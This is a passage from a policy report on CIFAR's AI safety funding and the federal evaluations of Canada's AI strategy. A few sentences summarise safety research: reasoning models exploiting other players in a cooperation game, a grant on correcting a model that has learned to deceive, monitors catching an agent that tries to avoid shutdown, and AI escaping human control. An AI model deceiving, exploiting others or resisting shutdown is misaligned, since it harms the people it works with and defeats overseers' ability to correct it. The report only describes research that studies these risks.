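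David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal worry that people could gradually lose control of governments and companies without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which they wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. The argument is hard to test because nothing quite like it has happened before, though countries that live off oil and have little need for their citizens' taxes are a partial comparison.

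Both papers appeared in early 2025, so CIFAR's safety grants cannot have paid for them. Duvenaud, Krueger and Roger Grosse are not on any of the 24 projects. Grosse studies which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Removing an example and retraining the model would show that example's effect directly, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Grosse and colleagues estimate the effect mathematically instead, and in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) they made the estimates more accurate. The technique could help explain where a harmful behaviour came from.

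The program supports Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto, who is on two of the projects. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Jin and colleagues had language models play a game in which each player could contribute to a common pot or keep its money and still share in what the others put in. Players could also pay to punish those who gave too little. Several ordinary models learned to cooperate, while models trained to reason at length often took advantage of the others. The result comes only from a game, but it suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. With a grant from February 2026, Jin plans to follow this up by using game theory to prove limits on what groups of AI agents can do wrong.

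CIFAR may have helped fund some of the other work through the Chairs' regular awards, which are flexible enough to cover it. New appointments can also add to safety research this way. AJung Moon, one of the Chairs named under AI for All, develops methods for checking that a whole robot is safe before anyone uses it, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

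### The dispute over scope

In February 2025 Papernot and Régis said the program would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination, rather than the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, to save resources and keep the program focused on safety.

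Lowey's account of their webinar gives no separate reason for putting existential risk later, but their other remarks suggest one. They presented safety as something Canada needs before it can use AI widely. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Régis said. People are more likely to lose trust over a fake video or a leaked medical record than over a distant catastrophe, and researchers can study those harms now. The argument also suited the politics of the time. Governments were turning from safety to adoption when CIFAR announced its first grants that June, as Karadeglija (2025) reported in *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

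The case for giving more weight to extreme risks comes largely from CIFAR's own Chairs. *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Khan, 2024) quotes Bengio's call at CAISI's launch for "robust safety guarantees" for the most advanced models. If AI could escape human control, waiting for clear evidence would be a mistake, because the research may take years and the damage may be permanent. Public money has a special role here because companies have commercial reasons to fix faults their customers notice, but weaker ones to study dangers that might force them to slow down. Theoretical work is also fairly cheap, with each of the February 2026 grants costing less than a quarter as much as a Network, so the limited budget is not a decisive objection.

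CIFAR never fully excluded these risks. It promises on its program page to cover both short- and long-term risks, and Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, named the international safety report led by Bengio as the first guide to its priorities. That report covers risks ranging from bias to AI agents that act in ways they shouldn't.

The later grants changed the balance somewhat. The alignment projects of February 2026 include one by Linglong Kong on whether further training can reliably correct a model that has learned to deceive. A month later, CIFAR returned to effects on society, with projects on persuasion, misinformation and professional certification for AI. The four alignment grants, together with Bengio's, McIlraith's and Gillian Hadfield's projects from the first round, total $960,000, a little under a quarter of the money awarded. The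 two Networks received $1.4 million. Some of the research would help with both kinds of problem, since a good monitor could catch an agent that leaks private data as well as one that tries to avoid being shut down.

Ottawa has since put much more money into the long-term problem, but not through CIFAR. In September 2026 it announced $150 million for Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, as Yoon (2026) reported in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* Germany promised another €100 million, and LawZero (2026) put the combined commitment at up to $300 million. Canada's share is more than five times what CIFAR has for its entire safety program. CIFAR could reasonably leave Bengio's approach to LawZero and spend its own money on other ideas, including other ways to control advanced AI.

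### The $50 million in AI for All

AI for All promises $50 million to expand CAISI, but CIFAR's share is not known. The Government of Canada lists three uses for the money: tracking new risks, technical research and open evaluations of AI models. CIFAR is an obvious candidate for the technical research. Evaluations are closer to what CAISI and the National Research Council already do, and the government might want to track risks itself.

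If CIFAR received the same share as in 2024, it would get another $27 million. But the government has not promised to divide the money the same way, and CIFAR has yet to award most of its first $27 million. An official could fairly argue that evaluations need the new money more urgently. A later end date might help CIFAR more than a larger budget, because it could offer safety researchers awards that run past March 2029.

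## How to judge whether the strategy works

ISED has evaluated CIFAR's part in the strategy twice. ISED (2022) examined the first phase, along with CIFAR's other federal funding, from April 2016 to March 2021. ISED's evaluation of the second phase covers November 2020 to March 2025. It lists the strategy's two final aims as keeping Canada competitive in AI research and getting economic and social benefits from the country's AI industry. The department's audit and evaluation branch carried out both studies, so the department was evaluating a strategy it funds.

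The second evaluation is dated January 2025, which must be a mistake. It includes results for the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, and ISED (2025) still listed it among the evaluations to be finished in June 2025. The real date is probably January 2026. If so, ministers had the findings about five months before they released AI for All, but CIFAR and the institutes did not have them when they asked for more money in July 2025.

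### Whom ISED asked

For the second evaluation, ISED reviewed documents and program data, carried out four case studies, interviewed 38 people and drew on five surveys. The response rates varied a lot:

| Group surveyed | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| Leaders of company projects funded through the Global Innovation Clusters | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Mila's industry partners | 68 of 228 | 30% |
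| The Vector Institute's industry partners | 34 of 112 | 30% |
| Amii's industry partners | 67 of 334 | 20% |

Sixty per cent is a good response rate for a survey of busy professors. The industry results are weaker evidence because companies that gained from working with an institute were probably more willing to reply, and because Vector surveyed its own partners.

A bigger problem is that ISED lists no interviews with outside critics or with researchers who had turned down a Chair. Six interviews were with ISED managers, 14 with executives or board members of organisations that received the money, and 18 with Chairs or members of the strategy's advisory committees. In 2022 ISED warned that people who run or benefit from a program may describe it too favourably. The second evaluation doesn't include this in its list of limitations, though the warning applies just as much.

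### Talent

CIFAR and the institutes did well against most of their targets:

| Measure | Target | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 135 | 113 (2021–22) | 129 (2023–24) |
| Graduates supervised by Chairs | 160 | 254 (2022–23) | 310 (2023–24) |
| Research teams at the institutes | 150 | 175 (2021–22) | 360 (2023–24) |
| Active partnerships | 250 | 314 (2021–22) | 357 (2023–24) |

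Every result except the number of Chairs was above its target from the earliest year that ISED reports. The target for peer-reviewed papers was 550 a year, but the first evaluation had already counted 880 in 2020–21. Some first-phase targets were even easier to meet. For example, the target for international policy consultations was five by 2023, and the Chairs had reported 118 by 2021. Beating targets like these shows that the program was active and growing, but not that it exceeded reasonable expectations.

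The target for Chairs was harder, but it isn't clear why 135 was the right number. People ISED interviewed for the 2022 evaluation, when there were about 105 Chairs, thought the strategy had already created a "critical mass" of researchers. In May 2026, when there were 143, Strome told Hemmadi that "we have reached our absolute critical mass". The government now aims for nearly 200.

A better test is whether the program brought people to Canada or kept them there. In the second survey, 61 per cent of Chairs said they had considered a post abroad: 40 per cent had looked only at foreign institutions and 21 per cent at both foreign and Canadian ones. The figure in the first survey was 75 per cent, or 39 of 52 Chairs. (The samples are too small to make much of the drop.)

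ISED takes these answers as evidence that the program helps attract and retain researchers. They do show that many Chairs were willing to look elsewhere, and an award cannot retain someone who would never have left. But a researcher can consider a job without having an offer, and the survey did not establish whether the award, the university, family or something else decided where the Chairs worked. It also covered only people who had accepted a Chair and still held one, so it missed anyone who had chosen Stanford instead or had left for xAI.

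The award could plausibly have made the difference by raising professors' pay. ISED found that, at one institute from January 2019 to March 2021, 42 per cent of the Chairs' money went to graduate students and 40 per cent to extra salary for the Chairs themselves. If that was typical, the first awards added roughly $80,000 a year to a professor's pay, which could easily be enough to match an offer from another university.

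### Canada's share of the best researchers

The most uncomfortable figure in the second evaluation is Canada's falling share of the world's elite AI researchers. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, estimated that 10 per cent of them worked in Canada in 2019 and 3 per cent in 2022. Canada fell from second place, behind the United States, to sixth. The number of Chairs more than doubled over roughly the same period.

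ISED says Canada kept adding researchers but other countries added them faster. This is possible, but for Canada's share to fall that far without any drop in its numbers, the elite group would have had to more than triple, and ISED gives no head counts. It is also unclear how elite the group is, because ISED describes it as the top 0.5 per cent, while The Logic's *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* puts it at about the top 2 per cent. Canada's part of such a group must be small, so a few researchers moving to or from Canada could change the ranking.

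The Logic also reported that the share of top researchers who stayed in Canada after graduate study there had fallen from half to 37.5 per cent. ISED counted 310 graduates whom Chairs supervised in 2023–24 but did not report how many took jobs in Canada, the figure most needed to judge a strategy for building national talent.

An older ranking that places Canada higher is still cited. A paper from a May 2025 conference that the C.D. Howe Institute (2025) held with CIFAR put Canada second, with 10 per cent of top-tier researchers, and gave its source as the OECD in 2024. The numbers match MacroPolo's for 2019, so they probably come indirectly from that estimate.

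There does not seem to be a newer count on the same basis. More recent rankings measure other things:

- In its 2024–25 impact report, CIFAR put Canada fifth for the 100 most-cited AI papers, fifth for new AI start-ups and sixth for AI research and development.
- On the Tortoise index, which compares countries' investment, innovation and use of AI, Canada was third in the G7 in 2023–24. The target was fourth or better.
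- On Stanford University's index of "AI vibrancy", the target was second place and Canada came third. ISED blamed slow adoption of AI by businesses and slow commercialization.

Ranking fifth or sixth in the world is very good for a country of about 40 million people. One might also expect that rank as larger countries start to spend heavily on a field that Canada entered early. The rankings cannot show whether Canada would have placed lower without the Chairs.

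Supporters sometimes cite Canada's rise of 20 places, to fourth, between 2015 and 2019 in a measure of how many LinkedIn members with AI skills were moving in and out of each country. The Chairs can have had little to do with most of that rise, because CIFAR did not announce the first ones until December 2018. According to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, ISED took the ranking from an impact assessment of the strategy that CIFAR had commissioned from the consultancy Accenture.

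### Research

Forty-two per cent of the Chairs who answered ISED's survey said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. About half said it would have gone ahead, but with a different scope, quality or timing. Sixty-five per cent said CIFAR's networks had affected the direction of their work.

The answers have some value. In the first evaluation, only 24 per cent of the members of CIFAR's other research groups said their work depended on CIFAR funding, a smaller share than among Chairs. Those members receive much less money than Chairs do, so one would expect this difference if people were answering honestly.

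However, 48 Chairs did not reply, and 42 per cent of the 72 who did is about 30 people. The true figure could be anywhere from 25 per cent, if none of the missing Chairs would have agreed with them, to 65 per cent, if all of them would have. Most Chairs also had another source of funding. In the first survey, 43 of 51 had grants from the main federal research agencies.

The main difficulty would remain even with a larger sample. Measuring an award's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the award, which nobody can observe. ISED asked the Chairs to imagine it. They had good reason to favour the program when they were unsure, because many would soon need a renewal, and even a candid professor may not know which other grants or job offers they would have received.

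CIFAR could compare Chairs with researchers whom the institutes nominated but it turned down, or with professors elsewhere in Canada who had similar records at the start. If, for example, 80 per cent of Chairs and 75 per cent of the comparison group were still in Canada after five years, the award would seem to have raised retention by about five percentage points. CIFAR may have rejected too few nominees for a good comparison, and foreign universities may try hardest to recruit the Chairs, which would make the program look less effective than it is. The comparison would still be much better evidence than a survey of recipients.

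### Third in the world?

When CIFAR announced the new Chairs in May 2026, Davidson called them "the third-highest impact AI research cluster in the world" but did not explain the ranking. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), a briefing book prepared for Solomon, describes the ranking as per researcher and places the Chairs behind Google and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Informatics but ahead of Meta, MIT, Oxford and Stanford. The institutes made the same "per researcher" claim in their July 2025 letter, according to The Canadian Press.

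The comparison is per person. Google and Stanford each have far more AI researchers than CIFAR has Chairs, so their total output is probably much larger. A per-person average also favours the Chairs because a committee picked them for their research records, while Stanford's average includes people no such committee would have chosen. The fair comparison would be with Stanford's best 130 or so. A few extremely well-cited people, Bengio above all, could also raise the Chairs' average far above the typical Chair's figure.

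Neither CIFAR nor ISED gives a source, a period or a definition of impact for the ranking, so outsiders can't check it, though it may be accurate. Even a sound ranking would mostly show that CIFAR chose good researchers, many of whom were already famous when they received the award.

### Companies and patents

Chairs reported the 18 spin-off companies in the second survey. In the first, nine of the 52 respondents said they had created one. The two figures should not be added, since the same person could have reported the same company in both surveys.

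Patents are harder to compare because the evaluations report them differently. ISED found in 2022 that 13 Chairs had made 29 patent applications and that 16 patents had been granted. For the second phase, ISED gives only percentages: 23 per cent of respondents reported granted patents and 11 per cent had licensed their intellectual property. The number of AI patents filed nationally rose from 158 in 2021–22 to 248 in 2022–23, according to CIFAR's *Deloitte report Canada leads the world in AI talent concentration* (2023). Deloitte produced that report with CIFAR and the three institutes, and the national totals do not show how many of the patents were connected to them.

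In ISED's surveys, 58 per cent of businesses that worked with the institutes reported moderate or significant gains in productivity, but only 12 per cent reported higher revenue and 4 per cent higher profit. Some projects may have been too recent to affect revenue or profit. Companies may also find it easier to say that a tool saves time than to find the savings in their accounts.

The wider economy has changed less than the strategy's supporters hoped. According to ISED, 4.7 per cent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, which ranked the country 28th in the OECD. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, argued in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* that leadership in research had not led to broad gains in innovation or productivity. This is a fair criticism of Canada's AI policy as a whole, but research awards for professors were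 never likely to persuade ordinary businesses to buy software.

### Who owns the results

Toope's answer in 2022 did not end the complaint that foreign companies benefit most from the strategy. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer, told the House of Commons science committee that "we fund our research institutions to exfiltrate value around artificial intelligence", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton (no relation), whose research he said belongs to Google. That example is a poor test of the strategy, because Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013, four years before the strategy began. If anything, Ottawa was trying to prevent this kind of loss.

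CIFAR's partners accept part of the criticism. In their letter, the institutes told the government that Canadian intellectual property and the people behind it "frequently leave the country", as The Canadian Press reported, and used this to argue for more money. ISED also found that American companies dominate purchases of Canadian AI intellectual property and that 62 per cent of venture capital investment in 2022–23 was foreign.

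There is no count of who owns the Chairs' patents. The closest figure is that 68 per cent of the intellectual property they generated was successfully filed in other countries, but this is weak evidence of ownership, because a Canadian company that wants to sell in the United States needs protection there too. CIFAR or ISED could match the Chairs' names against public patent records and list the owners. This would be a modest piece of work and would settle more of the argument than another round of interviews. It would not settle all of it, because most of the Chairs' output is published research that anyone can use, and a company with more engineers and computing power can usually make more use of it.

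Defenders of the strategy usually reply that it was meant to build talent and research, so the absence of Canadian technology giants does not make it a failure. U15 Canada (2025), which represents the country's leading research universities, credits it with building national strength by putting people first. This defence is convincing for the first phase. In its 2022 evaluation, ISED counted partnerships with Microsoft, Google, Samsung and Facebook as a success, which suggests that the strategy did not aim to keep foreign companies out. The defence is less convincing after 2021, when the government made commercialization one of the strategy's three parts.

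AI for All makes Canadian control of AI a much more explicit goal. The Government of Canada now promises to strengthen sovereignty and help Canadian businesses compete. But some experts complained that the plan lacked intellectual property reform, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. Without new ownership rules, the ideas produced by additional Chairs could benefit whichever company, Canadian or foreign, is best placed to use them.

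### A coordinator for part of the system

CIFAR has no authority over the innovation clusters, the bodies that supply computing power or the many other federal AI programs, and ISED found that some people involved were confused about this. Coordination between the strategy's own parts was mostly informal. Interviewees saw advantages in using several small organisations, which can specialise and spread projects around the country, but said this also duplicated work and raised management costs. They wanted ISED to take a stronger role.

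The clearest example of the problem is the delay to a $40 million project to give AI researchers, including Chairs, more computing power. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a national non-profit, was supposed to select the systems in the spring of 2023 but ran almost two years late. It spent nothing on the project in 2022–23 and about $1.2 million of a planned $2.3 million the following year. Meanwhile, large language models were sharply increasing demand for computing power. Some of the delay came from an equipment shortage, which no coordinator could have fixed. But the parties also took a long time to agree on how to share the processors, and the institutes said nobody had told them clearly how long approvals would take.

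The strategy's second phase also set aside no money for international work. After 2021, governments began to discuss AI rules and safety with each other much more often and expected Canada to take part, so CIFAR and the institutes paid for some of this work from their own budgets. Excluding the strategy's money, about 60 per cent of CIFAR's funding comes from non-federal sources, so donors and provinces were probably helping to pay for work that mainly served federal policy.

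ISED's evaluators made three recommendations. The department should look for ways to coordinate the strategy's parts with each other and with ISED's other AI programs. It should work with the Digital Research Alliance to make funding procedures and timelines clearer, and apply the lessons to later computing projects. It should also consider specific funding for CIFAR's international work on subjects such as responsible AI. In all three, the evaluators ask ISED to "explore" something, which will make it hard to tell later whether it has done enough. They don't ask for better evidence of what the strategy causes. The 2022 evaluation had at least recommended more reliable publication data, after finding double-counting and some implausibly high numbers in CIFAR's records.

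ISED does not appear to have published a response to this evaluation. Its online index lists none, though it includes a separate management response to a 2020–21 evaluation of another research funder, the Canada Foundation for Innovation. ISED tracks the commitments it makes after evaluations, so a response may exist internally.

ISED has scheduled its evaluation of CAISI for 2029–30, a fiscal year that starts the day after CIFAR's $27 million agreement for the safety program ends. Unless ISED evaluates CAISI earlier or extends the agreement, it will have to decide whether to renew CIFAR's funding before it has the results.
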